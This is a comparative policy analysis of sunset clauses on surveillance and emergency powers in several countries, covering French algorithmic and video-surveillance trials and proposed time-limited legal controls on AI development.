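All four American renewals in the table followed public disclosures about surveillance. Lauenroth acknowledges that in the best-known cases since 2000, a leak, an internal investigation or a revelation of abuse started the debate, rather than the expiry date, but he argues that a coming deadline makes people take the debate more seriously. As evidence, he counts the articles with "Section 702" in their titles on Lawfare, a website about national security law. There were five in 2018, all about that January's renewal, and 27 in 2023, when the section was next due to expire. The comparison cannot separate the deadline's effect from that of the FBI's misuse of the data, which was also in the news in 2023.

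The 2006 renewal is a partial exception, because both chambers approved safeguards for section 215 before the *New York Times* revealed the wiretaps. Germany's 2011 reform and Australia's 2020 abolition of detention did not depend on a comparable scandal. A change of coalition helped in Germany, and official reviews helped in Australia.

Disclosure can also lead Congress to authorize surveillance instead of restricting it. When the government's warrantless wiretaps became public in 2005, the law behind them had no approaching expiry date that lawmakers could use to bargain for changes. Congress authorized similar surveillance in 2007, after a dispute in the FISA court.

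The history of Section 215 lets us compare the effects of deadlines and scandals on a single power. Congress renewed it four times without changes between 2009 and 2011, when few members understood how the government used it. After Snowden's disclosures, a reform bill won 58 votes in the Senate in November 2014, two short of the 60 it needed, more than six months before the deadline. The disclosures and the deadline together produced the USA FREEDOM Act in 2015.

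Control of the Senate and the legal position also changed in those months, which weakens this comparison. Two votes eight days apart in May 2015 are better evidence. Early on 23 May, 57 senators voted to take up the House's reform bill. On 31 May, hours before the powers expired, 77 did. The appeals court had ruled before the first vote, and no comparable disclosure came between the two. The main change was that a two-month extension had failed and time had run out, so senators who preferred an unchanged renewal had to choose between the reform bill and a lapse. On 2 June, 67 senators voted to pass the bill.

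The appeals court had already found the telephone programme unlawful and might have ended it without Congress. The deadline probably had more effect on when Congress acted and what replaced the programme than on whether bulk collection eventually ended.

A court ruling did more than the expiry date to end Britain's detention without trial. In Germany, the Constitutional Court forced changes to subscriber data rules that had no expiry date.

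An expiry date can also delay reform. Lauenroth notes that Congress did not add safeguards to Section 702 until more than four years after Snowden's disclosures, and he thinks the deadline made it act. Gersen's theory suggests that legislators also delay because blocking the renewal of a law that expires within a few years takes less effort than repealing it. He expects this effect to be weaker when the deadline is far away, because people then treat the law as permanent.

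Lauenroth also expects expiry dates to affect how officials behave between deadlines, because presidents who fear losing a power are likely to interpret it narrowly and be more open about its use. In 2023 the Biden administration did release an unprecedented number of documents about Section 702, including court opinions and reviews of the FBI's searches.

The telephone programme is strong evidence against the first part of this claim. The government won its broad reading of section 215 less than three months after Congress gave the section a new expiry date in 2006. The risk of losing the power did not prevent this, probably because the government could keep its interpretation secret from most of the legislators who would vote on the next renewal.

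## Which design features go with real expiry

Congress renewed section 215 nine times and then let it lapse in 2020, although the rules for renewing it had not changed. The wording of the clause therefore cannot explain why the last deadline ended differently. Comparing section 215 with temporary powers in other countries gives some idea of what can. (A dash in the table marks a point that is unclear.)

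| Power | Term | Who renews, and how | Can members amend the renewal? | Outside review | Reported use | Fallback position | Carry-over clause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: section 215, roving wiretaps, lone wolf | 5 weeks to 4½ years | Congress, by act; usually 60 senators | Yes, if leaders allow it | Federal watchdog, 2014 | Bulk phone records until 2015; lone wolf unused to 2009 | Narrower law from before 2001 | Open-ended for old cases | Lapsed 2020 |
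| US: Section 702 | 10 days to almost 6 years | As above | Yes, if leaders allow it | FISA court, yearly | 349,823 targets in 2025 | Individual court orders | To March 2027 | Lapsed June 2026; collection continues |
| Canada: investigative hearings | About 5 years | Both houses, by resolution | No | None | One order, no testimony | Ordinary criminal law | Applications already before a judge | Lapsed 2007 and 2018; repealed 2019 |
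| Canada: preventive arrest | About 5 years | Both houses, by resolution | No | None | Never | Peace bonds | Very limited | Lapsed 2007, 2018 and 2024; revived twice |
| Germany: intelligence requests | 4 to 5 years | Parliament, by act | Yes | Partly, from 2010 | 121 orders in 3 years | Law of 2001 | – | Permanent 2020 |
| Australia: ASIO questioning | 1 to 10 years | Parliament, by act | Yes | Permanent monitor | 20 warrants in 22 years | No ASIO power to compel answers | – | Renewed seven times |
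| Australia: ASIO detention | 1 to 10 years | Parliament, by act | Yes | Permanent monitor | Never | Questioning warrants | – | Abolished 2020 |
| UK: exclusion orders | 6 months, then 1 year | Both houses, by order | No | Official reviewers | Some still in force in 1997 | Ordinary criminal law | – | Lasting expiry 1998 |
| UK: detention of foreign suspects | 15 months, then 1 year | Both houses, by order | No | Committee of senior politicians | Detainees held until 2005 | Release or deportation | – | Control orders replaced it |
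| UK: control orders, then TPIMs | 1 year, then 5 | Both houses, by order | No | Independent reviewer | Two notices in November 2025 | No restrictions | – | Still in force |
| UK: 28-day detention | Up to 1 year | Both houses, by order | No | Former chief prosecutor, 2010–11 | 11 people, all in the first year | 14 days | None | Lasting expiry 2011 |
| UK: Coronavirus Act | 2 years | Ministers, for 6 months; Commons votes every 6 months | No | Ministers' own reports | Varied widely | Public health act of 1984 | – | Most provisions expired by March 2022 |

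### Rare use and a tolerable fallback

Rare use makes a power easier to give up, but a government can also keep a rarely used power in reserve. Several of the powers that ended had hardly been used, including 28-day detention, ASIO's detention warrants and Canada's two powers. But Canada's Parliament revived its two powers in 2013 despite their rare use. ASIO rarely uses its questioning power and British ministers rarely use TPIMs, yet both remain in force. Section 702 lapsed even though it was probably the most heavily used power in the table.

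Whether officials had a tolerable fallback matches the outcomes better. Officials had another power they could still use in place of 28-day detention, Canada's preventive arrest, ASIO's detention warrants and the Coronavirus Act. TPIMs have no such fallback and are still in force.

Britain offers a nearly fair comparison, because in the winter of 2010–11 the same government decided the future of two powers at once. Both 28-day detention and control orders needed a yearly continuation order that Parliament could not amend. Ministers let 28-day detention expire but replaced control orders with terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIMs). The main difference was what law would remain if each power lapsed, although use differed too, since some suspects were still under control orders.

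Two cases do not fit the explanation that powers expire when the fallback is tolerable. Exclusion orders ended without a milder version replacing them. In Germany, the fallback was the law under which the intelligence services had worked until 2002, but parliament never went back to it. The explanation also risks being circular, because a fallback looks tolerable once a legislature has accepted it.

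### A visible end, weak governments, courts and reviewers

The cases are mixed on whether a visible end to the emergency makes powers more likely to expire. Most of the Coronavirus Act expired as the pandemic eased, but most of the Prevention of Terrorism powers continued after the conflict in Northern Ireland ended, although ministers had dropped exclusion orders a month before the peace agreement.

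Whether supporters of a renewal need votes from their opponents seems to matter more than whether one party controls the government. Governments without secure majorities have lost some renewals, including Canada's minority government in 2007 and an Israeli coalition, on a tied vote, in 2021. Different parties controlled the two chambers of the US Congress when powers lapsed in 2020, but also in May 2011, when Congress extended the same powers for four years without changes. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers when Section 702 lapsed in 2026, but supporters of renewal still needed their opponents' votes because of the Senate's sixty-vote rule and the two-thirds rule for the House's last attempt. Neither explanation fits the Canadian lapse of 2018, when the Liberals had a Commons majority and allowed both powers to lapse.

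When courts have ruled against a power, legislatures have mostly replaced it, as with detention without trial and asset freezing in Britain and section 215 in the United States. Canada's Supreme Court upheld investigative hearings, but the Commons ended them less than three years later.

Governments have sometimes taken years to follow outside reviewers' advice, eleven for exclusion orders and eight for ASIO's detention warrants. In Germany, outside evaluators largely supported the powers they studied.

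Reviews by the government itself have a different weakness. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, quoted by Molloy and colleagues, complained that ministers' two-monthly reports on the Coronavirus Act gave "minimal detail" and ignored the effect on human rights. The first six-monthly debate, which was supposed to draw on those reports, lasted just over 90 minutes.

The features that drafters control most directly are the least consistently linked to expiry. The Prevention of Terrorism Acts lasted for decades despite their yearly terms. A ban on amendments worked against the Canadian government in 2007 but helped British governments for years. Both groups of American powers that lapsed had generous carry-over clauses, but Britain's 28-day limit lapsed without one.

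### Why twelve rows cannot settle the question

The table has too few rows to isolate the effect of any one of the six features: rare use, a tolerable fallback, a visible end, a weak government, a hostile ruling and outside review. If each is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and most never occur in the table's 12 rows. The rows also aren't fully independent, since five come from Britain and the two Australian powers were in the same law.

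Politics affects both the design of a sunset clause and whether the powers expire. A government with a safe majority can write a clause that is easy to renew, while one that needs opposition votes may have to accept a short term, as Australia's did in 2003. An outcome that seems to result from the clause's design may therefore result from the balance of votes in parliament. A change of government, which drafters cannot control, also came shortly before three of the expiries: exclusion orders in 1998, the Canadian powers in 2007 and 28-day detention in 2011.

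### The 2022 recommendations on drafting and review

In 2022, the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports parliaments abroad, published recommendations by Molloy and colleagues. They argue that a sunset clause succeeds if it leads to a proper review, even if the law then continues. Their advice is therefore meant to improve decisions about renewal, and may or may not lead to more expiries.

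They want each clause to identify exactly what expires and, if possible, to give a calendar date. Their model is the sentence "Part 1 expires on 30 September 2020" in a Scottish coronavirus act. They object to the British Coronavirus Act's formula of two years from "the day on which it is passed", because readers may not know that day. This is rather strict, since the date appears at the top of the act. They also want drafters to choose a date by which enough evidence will exist, work out in advance what gaps the expiry would leave, and write transitional rules for unfinished cases.

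Molloy and colleagues recommend that the law specify what a review must cover, when it takes place, who conducts it and what procedure they follow. Otherwise reviewers can avoid the most controversial parts. They cite a 2008 Tasmanian climate law that requires reviewers to examine how far the act is achieving its objectives, and requires the minister to consult business, scientific, environmental and community bodies. Reviews often take place after three to five years, but the right interval depends on when useful data will exist, and reviews that come too early may be superficial.

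An agency that reviews its own use of a power has the best access to the data but also a reason to present its work favourably. For sensitive subjects, Molloy and colleagues point to independent reviewers, such as the one required by the TPIM Act of 2011 in its original form. The minister had to appoint someone to examine the act every year and give Parliament the report.

These are sensible rules, but the table shows little sign that they would end more powers. Molloy and colleagues call the dates in the 28-day clause "a mystery", yet that limit expired on time and for good. Canada's 2019 clause had a clear deadline, but the compulsory review never began. Germany completed every review and made the powers permanent.

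Molloy and colleagues also complain that governments can extend powers without any explicit link to a thorough review. A legislature could fix this by requiring a published report before renewal, but a committee could then end a power by failing to report.

### Rising supermajorities

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004) proposes a much stronger design, intended mainly for mass detention after a terrorist attack on the scale of 11 September. The executive could act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature was not sitting. After that, the emergency would end unless the legislature extended it, and each extension would need a larger majority than the last, up to 80 percent. The table applies these thresholds to the US House of Representatives, assuming that all 435 members vote.

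| Period | Share of votes needed | Votes to continue | Votes to end the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two or three months | Majority | 218 | 218 |
| Next two months | 60% | 261 | 175 |
| Next two months | 70% | 305 | 131 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 348 | 88 |

Ackerman expects the thresholds to affect behaviour well before a vote fails. A president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use the powers cautiously. Legislators who fear looking weak can support the emergency at first, when a majority would approve it anyway, then vote against it later and point to their earlier support. Ackerman would give opposition parties most of the seats on the oversight committees and access to all the documents, so that the minority can judge whether the powers are needed. If an emergency lapsed, the threshold for declaring a new one would fall in steps every two months,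 so the government could not immediately start again with a bare majority.

The long PATRIOT Act renewal of March 2006 won 59% of the votes cast in the House, so it would have failed under even a 60% requirement. The Section 702 renewals of 2018 and 2024 won 61% and 65%. Under a different rule, though, leaders would have offered more concessions and some members would have voted differently.

Under Ackerman's proposal, a minority could end a power the country still needs. The last stage requires an 80% vote, so 88 representatives could overrule 347. Ackerman accepts that small parties would gain a veto, and considers this a protection against governments that exploit an emergency. He expects that repeated, devastating attacks would still produce the required majority.

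That answer is reasonable if everyone can see the danger and legislators vote only on whether the state of emergency is necessary, but they may vote for other reasons. In June 2026 Democrats withheld their votes on Section 702 because of an appointment. Under an 80% rule, a group could make similar demands with about half the votes now needed to block a bill in the Senate. Giving the minority access to documents would help when threats are secret, but not with this kind of bargaining.

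Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, object that Ackerman's scheme is "short when it needs to be long". In their view, much of the effective work against terrorism is the routine collection, translation and comparison of information, which needs narrow, lasting powers. This is a strong argument against applying Ackerman's thresholds to surveillance, and a weaker one against applying them to mass detention. They also point out that hundreds of days is not a short time. If attacks came every five years, they argue, six-month emergencies would take up a very large share of the time, though the actual figure would be ten percent.

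*Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule 2006) argues that Ackerman's diagnosis rules out his own remedy. One difficulty is that politicians who exploit panic, as Ackerman fears they will, have little reason to adopt or respect his proposed thresholds. In the United States, a later Congress could also repeal the thresholds by simple majority if they were in an ordinary statute, whereas a constitutional rule would be harder to remove.

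South Africa is one of two countries that require a larger majority for later extensions of an emergency. Under section 37 of its constitution, according to the text on Acts Online, a state of emergency lasts up to 21 days. A majority of the National Assembly's members can extend it once, for up to three months, and every later extension needs 60%. Ackerman welcomed this as the first rising threshold in any constitution but doubted that 60% was high enough, because the African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats. The party won 159 seats in 2024, so a government would now need votes from other parties.

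Kenya's thresholds are higher. According to the Kenya Law Reform Commission, an emergency lasts up to 14 days, the first extension needs the votes of two thirds of all members of the National Assembly, and later ones need three quarters. Each extension can last up to two months. Neither country appears to have held a contested vote on a second extension.

A high threshold for extending emergency powers gives a government a reason to look for another law without one. South Africa's government did not use section 37 during the pandemic. It instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which a minister could extend month by month without a vote in parliament, and kept it in place for about two years. Solidarity (2021), a trade union, explained in a submission to parliament that regulations under a state of disaster must still comply with the Bill of Rights, whereas a state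 of emergency allows the government to suspend some rights. The powers were therefore weaker in law, but one question in the Supreme Court of Appeal case *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs* was whether the state of disaster had in effect been a state of emergency.

### A limit on the number of renewals

The oldest example is Roman. In a crisis the consuls could appoint a dictator for six months, with no renewal. Ackerman reports that about ninety men held the office over three centuries and that none stayed beyond the limit. (Sulla and Caesar later took the title without it.)

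Poland's constitution allows a state of emergency of up to 90 days and one extension of up to 60 days, with the consent of the Sejm, the lower house. Ackerman objects that the emergency must then end regardless of conditions, and that a gap between the law and reality encourages officials to break it.

Poland used the rule in September 2021, when it declared an emergency along its border with Belarus to keep out migrants, as well as journalists and aid workers. The Sejm granted the one extension. By the time it expired in early December, parliament had passed an ordinary law that let the interior minister keep barring people from the border area, so the government had no need to break the law in the way Ackerman feared.

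The British time limits on the terrorism act of 1984, the asset-freezing act of 2010 and Scotland's first coronavirus act had similar results. Each time, ministers had to bring a bill that members could amend, but the new act kept all or some of the powers.

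## Expiry dates in AI surveillance laws and proposed AI controls

France has put expiry dates on two kinds of automated state surveillance since 2015. Parliament made the first permanent in 2021 and has extended the second to the end of 2030. Neither measure controls the companies that develop AI. Temporary controls on those companies are still mostly proposals, so the French trials are the closest evidence of how expiry dates on AI controls might work.

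### Algorithms that search communications data

The intelligence law of 24 July 2015 let French intelligence services use algorithms on connection data, such as who contacts whom and when, as it passes through telephone and internet networks. The algorithms look for patterns that may reveal a threat from people the services do not yet know. In *Avis sur le projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire*, an opinion for the Senate's law committee, Jourda (2026) describes them as preset rules based on the services' experience, so they are simpler than most of what people now call AI. A unit under the prime minister runs them. The services see only the data an algorithm flags, and only after a second authorization.

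Parliament introduced the power as an experiment that would expire at the end of 2018, then in 2017 extended it to the end of 2020. The first algorithm went into service only in 2017, so Parliament had almost nothing to evaluate when it agreed to this first extension. In 2020 the government asked for another year, according to a committee report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house. *Amendement N° CL22* (Kervran, 2020) proposed seven months instead, and the committee agreed, but the final law gave the full year. In July 2021, five months before the new deadline, Parliament made the power permanent.

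The same law let the algorithms use full web addresses (URLs), which the services had wanted since 2020. A URL can show which page someone read or what they typed into a search engine, so it reveals part of the content of a communication.

In a debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du jeudi 23 mars 2023* (2023), opposition member Ugo Bernalicis recalled a promise to stop the experiment if it did not work. He said that when reviews found it had met no operational goal, supporters answered that it had not been intrusive enough. The interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, interrupted to say that people on the ground thought it worked.

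The Constitutional Council, which had accepted the basic system in 2015, ended the use of URLs on 12 June 2025. Nobody had asked it to review the 2021 law, but it can examine an existing provision when a new law amends it, and Parliament had tried to extend the algorithms to organized crime. The Council struck down both the extension and the older permission to use URLs because Parliament had not specified what kinds of data the algorithms could analyse. The power was permanent, so the government lost part of it through constitutional review rather than an expiry date.

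In 2024 Parliament had also allowed the algorithms to search for foreign interference and threats to national defence until 1 July 2028. Article 32 of the *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) moved that date back by a year and added drug and arms trafficking. It also restored the use of URLs, but only for three defined categories, such as addresses that lead to material related to a threat.

The 2026 law includes a second version of its text, which takes effect on 1 July 2029 and limits the algorithms to terrorism. Like the British clause that returned detention without charge to 14 days, this gives ministers a milder power to fall back on. But the permission to use URLs against terrorism has no expiry date.

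The government must report on the temporary uses by 1 January 2029. Only the parliamentary intelligence delegation, a small group of members who work in secret, receives the version that describes the algorithms. The law also requires a report before 1 July 2026, more than six weeks before the law was signed, because Parliament copied that duty from the 2024 law. Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026) reported in June that the government had sent the chairs of the law and defence committees a review of how the services had used the algorithms against terrorism.

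The services had put eight algorithms into operation by 2026, and six were still running. Each takes about 18 months to design. In May 2026, almost nine years after the first one started, the delegation found the technique of real interest but the results uneven. It thought final conclusions would be premature because the algorithms take so long to adjust. The original term of about three and a half years was therefore very unlikely to be long enough to show whether the technique worked.

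The shorter deadlines inside the system may constrain it more. An algorithm's first authorization lasts two months, and each renewal lasts four. Each renewal request must include the number and relevance of the algorithm's detections, and an independent commission gives its opinion before the prime minister decides.

### Cameras at the Olympic Games

In May 2023 the French Parliament let the authorities test software that analyses video from security cameras and drones at sporting, recreational and cultural events. The software alerts an operator to things like abandoned objects or sudden crowd movements, but may not use facial recognition. Parliament approved the trial for the 2024 Paris Olympics but allowed it to run until March 2025.

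An amendment in the Assemblée nationale would have ended the trial on 31 December 2024, six months earlier than the bill then proposed, and made the evaluation due the same day. Its sponsors wanted to stop anyone from assuming, before the results were in, that the software would become permanent. The final law set a date between the two, 31 March 2025.

In the evaluation, the software's performance varied with the task, and results for crowd movements were "still uncertain", according to extracts that a member read out in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026* (2026). The upper house, the Sénat, concluded in 2025 that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the software permanently or abandoning it. It saw several reasons for an extension, including praise from all the users, such as the Paris police and the national railway.

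A sunset clause is meant to make a power's supporters justify keeping it, but the Sénat treated unclear results as a reason to extend the trial. On that basis, a trial can continue indefinitely as long as its results remain unclear.

The video trial did lapse, but for a procedural reason. Parliament had added an extension to a bill on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension as unrelated to the original bill, although the software would have run in stations, among other places. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group, cited that ruling in a challenge to another law. The trial had already expired in March, and Parliament was still debating a bill to revive it in December, so the lapse lasted at least eight months. Later accounts usually describe the revival as an extension.

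The new bill concerned the Winter Olympics of February 2030, but it ended the trial on 31 December 2027, more than two years before the Games, so another request to extend it was predictable from the start. *Amendement N° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) would have ended the trial a year earlier, but the committee rejected it.

In 2026 the government asked for the next extension, until 31 December 2030, partly to cover the Winter Games, according to Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*. Senator Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie complained that the software failed on crowd movements and weapons and was uneven on abandoned objects. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called the software "indispensable" and said it only alerted people who had too many screens to watch.

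The extension dropped out of the bill in the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, and the government had to restore it there with an amendment. Amirshahi, Arrighi and other members of the Green group proposed keeping the 2027 date because no evaluation had convincingly shown that the software worked. Parliament passed the law in July with the 2030 date. In August the Constitutional Council upheld most of it. La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien* does not list the video trial among the rejected provisions.

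The law also widened the trial to places open to the public that are especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence, even when no event is taking place. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) says that an authorization there can last three months and that officials can renew it for as long as the threat persists. The transport minister, quoted in Başhoruz's *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l'essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* (2026), named the Gare du Nord in Paris and airports among the possible sites. La Quadrature du Net calls this a strategy of "small steps", and the successive extensions fit that description, whether or not anyone planned them.

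| Power | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms against terrorism | 31 December 2018 | Renewal to 31 December 2020 |
| Algorithms against terrorism | 31 December 2020 | Renewal to 31 December 2021 |
| Algorithms against terrorism | 31 December 2021 | Made permanent in July 2021; URLs added |
| Algorithms for defence and foreign interference | 1 July 2028 | Moved in 2026 to 1 July 2029; organized crime added |
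| Video analysis | 31 March 2025 | Lapse, then revival to 31 December 2027 |
| Video analysis | 31 December 2027 | Moved in 2026 to 31 December 2030; more sites added |

Parliament settled each of the last two deadlines more than a year early. Acting early avoids the rushed votes common in other countries, but it means Parliament decides before it has the evidence. The 2025 bill on the Winter Games contained a second date, 30 September 2027, apparently for the next evaluation of the video trial.

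### Four proposals for controlling AI development

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the U.S. Senate. The bill would require developers of the largest AI systems, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before release or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within about a year, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, so the sponsors seem to have intended the programme to lead to a permanent law.

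The best-known American proposal with an end date would have restricted regulators instead of developers. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. The bill passed by 215 votes to 214, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she had voted for it without knowing about the ban. In the Senate, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to cut the term to five years, but Blackburn soon withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

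If the ban on state AI regulation had passed, states would have regained the power to regulate when it expired, and AI companies would have been the ones asking for renewal.

Two plans from campaigners and researchers propose much longer restrictions. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes national laws and institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, for 20 years. Countries would use that time to build an international system of oversight. The 20 years are a goal rather than a sunset clause, because the restrictions would not end when the time is up.

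The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in the Senate bill, and tracks the chips needed for them. The halt is meant to be temporary but has no end date, since it would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk.

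| Proposal | Term | How it would be renewed | Who supervises or reviews | Fallback position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | 7 years | Act of Congress | Department of Energy | State laws and any permanent law passed by then |
| Ban on enforcing state AI laws | 10 years; 5 in the Senate compromise | Act of Congress | None | State AI laws apply again |
| ControlAI plan | 20 years as a goal | No expiry, so no renewal | National regulators | International oversight |
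| MIRI agreement | Until development is safe | No expiry, so no renewal | A new international body | Each country's own laws |

Only the first of the four is a time-limited AI control regime as defined here, with legal powers over developers and a stated end date.

### Applying the design features

Security powers were more likely to expire when the officials who used them had a tolerable fallback. It is harder to judge whether the Senate bill leaves one. If the programme ended without a successor, developers would be content with the remaining state laws, but people who fear a catastrophe would see a dangerous gap. The Department of Energy would lose access to the systems and has no milder power to return to.

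An AI halt probably could not rely on a visible end to the emergency either. People could see from infection figures when the pandemic was easing, but no comparable figure shows when advanced AI has become safe. MIRI's condition avoids an arbitrary date, but somebody still has to decide that it has been met. If the United States and China must both agree on that, the halt could easily outlast its purpose.

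Under the Senate bill, the department would report on a programme it runs itself, a weakness shared by many security reviews. A separate reviewer with access to the test results could correct this. Australia's Monitor had access to ASIO's files, though Parliament often ignored his advice.

US Senate procedure makes expiry easier than renewal, because 41 senators could end the testing programme by blocking an extension. Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each renewal would make blocking one even easier. He designed it to protect people from the state, but in an AI law it could let a small, well-funded minority end controls on private companies.

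### Where AI controls resemble security powers

Much of the evidence would again be secret. The Senate bill provides for classified testing, and the details of a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it. Most legislators would have to trust officials' summaries, as they did with the PATRIOT Act. But the companies would also know a good deal about their own systems and could dispute those summaries, which the targets of surveillance cannot do.

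Fear of blame would also encourage renewal. A legislator who voted to end the tests would be easy to blame after a disaster, even if the tests could not have prevented it. But renewal could also bring blame if voters thought the controls had eliminated jobs or let China take the lead, harms more visible than those of most surveillance powers.

An agency that runs the tests would acquire laboratories, and its staff and contractors would have an interest in keeping the tests. In France, La Quadrature du Net names Wintics and Videtics among the winners of the 2023 contracts for video software. Companies that sell AI testing would have a similar interest in renewal.

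### Where they differ

AI developers would usually want the controls to expire, and they can afford to campaign for it. Surveillance powers have rarely faced an opponent with that much money, since most people under surveillance do not know about it. Weak opposition is one of the main reasons that security powers survive, and it would apply less to AI controls. However, an established developer might favor renewal if it already meets the rules and a new competitor would find them expensive.

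Technology can also change a lot within one term. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, so a seven-year law passed that month would have lasted until 2025, well after ChatGPT's release. Its drafters could hardly have chosen sensible thresholds for the systems that existed by then. A threshold such as 10²⁶ calculations may become too low as computing gets cheaper, or too high if developers learn to build dangerous systems with less. This is a good reason to review the thresholds often, but that can be done without risking the expiry of the whole law.

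A government deciding whether to renew limits on AI development would also have to consider what its rivals were building, and might drop its limits because those rivals had none. Britain could let 28-day detention lapse without considering what other countries allowed.

Some treaties with end dates have been made permanent, and others have expired. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension of up to five years and expired in February 2026. An end date may persuade a distrustful government to sign, but that government then also knows when to be ready for the limits to end.

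### The case against a fixed end date

The main objection is that the controls could end while the danger remains. Legislators choose the date years in advance, and the controls can lapse without anyone judging that AI has become safe. A power can also lapse because of a dispute about something else, such as an appointment, as the record of Section 702 shows.

Such a lapse could be harder to repair than a lapse in surveillance powers. In 2015 Congress restored the PATRIOT Act powers within two days, and investigators could resume their work. If a developer publishes a dangerous model while AI controls have lapsed, other people can copy it, and no later law can ensure that every copy is deleted.

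A carry-over clause would reduce this risk. It could keep the controls in force for a year over any system already being trained or tested. But it would also make renewal easier to refuse, as the Section 702 clause did in June 2026.

A fallback written into the law would have more effect. The expiry date could end only the strictest controls and leave in place the duties to report large training runs and serious accidents. France's 2026 law works this way, although its fallback still favours the state.

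The second objection is that companies may wait for the law to expire. Suppose a law lets a developer release a system only once it passes a safety test. Preparing for the test takes two years and costs $1.5 billion, and the released system would earn $1 billion a year. If the law has six years left, preparing now brings in four extra years of income, or $4 billion, which is more than the preparation costs. If the law has three years left and is certain to expire, preparing brings in only one extra year of income, or $1 billion, so the company does better by waiting.

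The answer changes if the law might be renewed. If a company waits three years and a renewal then forces it to prepare after all, it can release its system only in year five instead of year two, and loses $3 billion. If the law expires, waiting saves it $0.5 billion. Preparing now is the better choice if the chance of a long renewal is above one in seven. Given how often security laws have been renewed, few companies could safely assume a lower chance. But they could also spend money on defeating the renewal, which would make waiting more attractive.

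Improving hardware creates a related problem for long pauses. If a given budget buys twice as much computing power every two years, it buys about 11 times as much after seven years and about 1,000 times as much after 20. A limit that expired all at once could therefore cause a sudden jump in the size of AI systems. Legislators could avoid this by raising the limit in steps and keeping the power to stop the next increase.

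### The case for one

The strongest argument for an expiry date is that controls on AI can be dangerous. The Senate bill would have officials prepare options that include nationalizing AI development. A government that controlled the most capable systems would have a strong reason to keep them, and could use them to watch or influence the people who might vote to take them away. Unless officials win a new vote, an expiry date ends their legal authority and gives courts and companies grounds to refuse their orders, though it cannot stop a government that is willing to ignore the law.

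This argument applies mainly to powers that concentrate control in the state, such as secret access to companies' models or the authority to take them over. It is much weaker for a rule that requires a company to test its product. A law could therefore put a short expiry date on those powers and make the testing rules permanent, with regular reviews of the thresholds. Congress did not divide the PATRIOT Act in this way.

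An expiry date might also win votes for controls that would otherwise fail, as Berman argues about counter-terrorism powers. Supporters of AI controls may welcome those votes, but they would then need a later legislature to renew the law despite industry opposition. People who worry about state power face the opposite risk, that later votes keep a harsh law in force. The French experiments are closer to this second risk, since each extension of the added purposes or the video trial also widened what the state could do.
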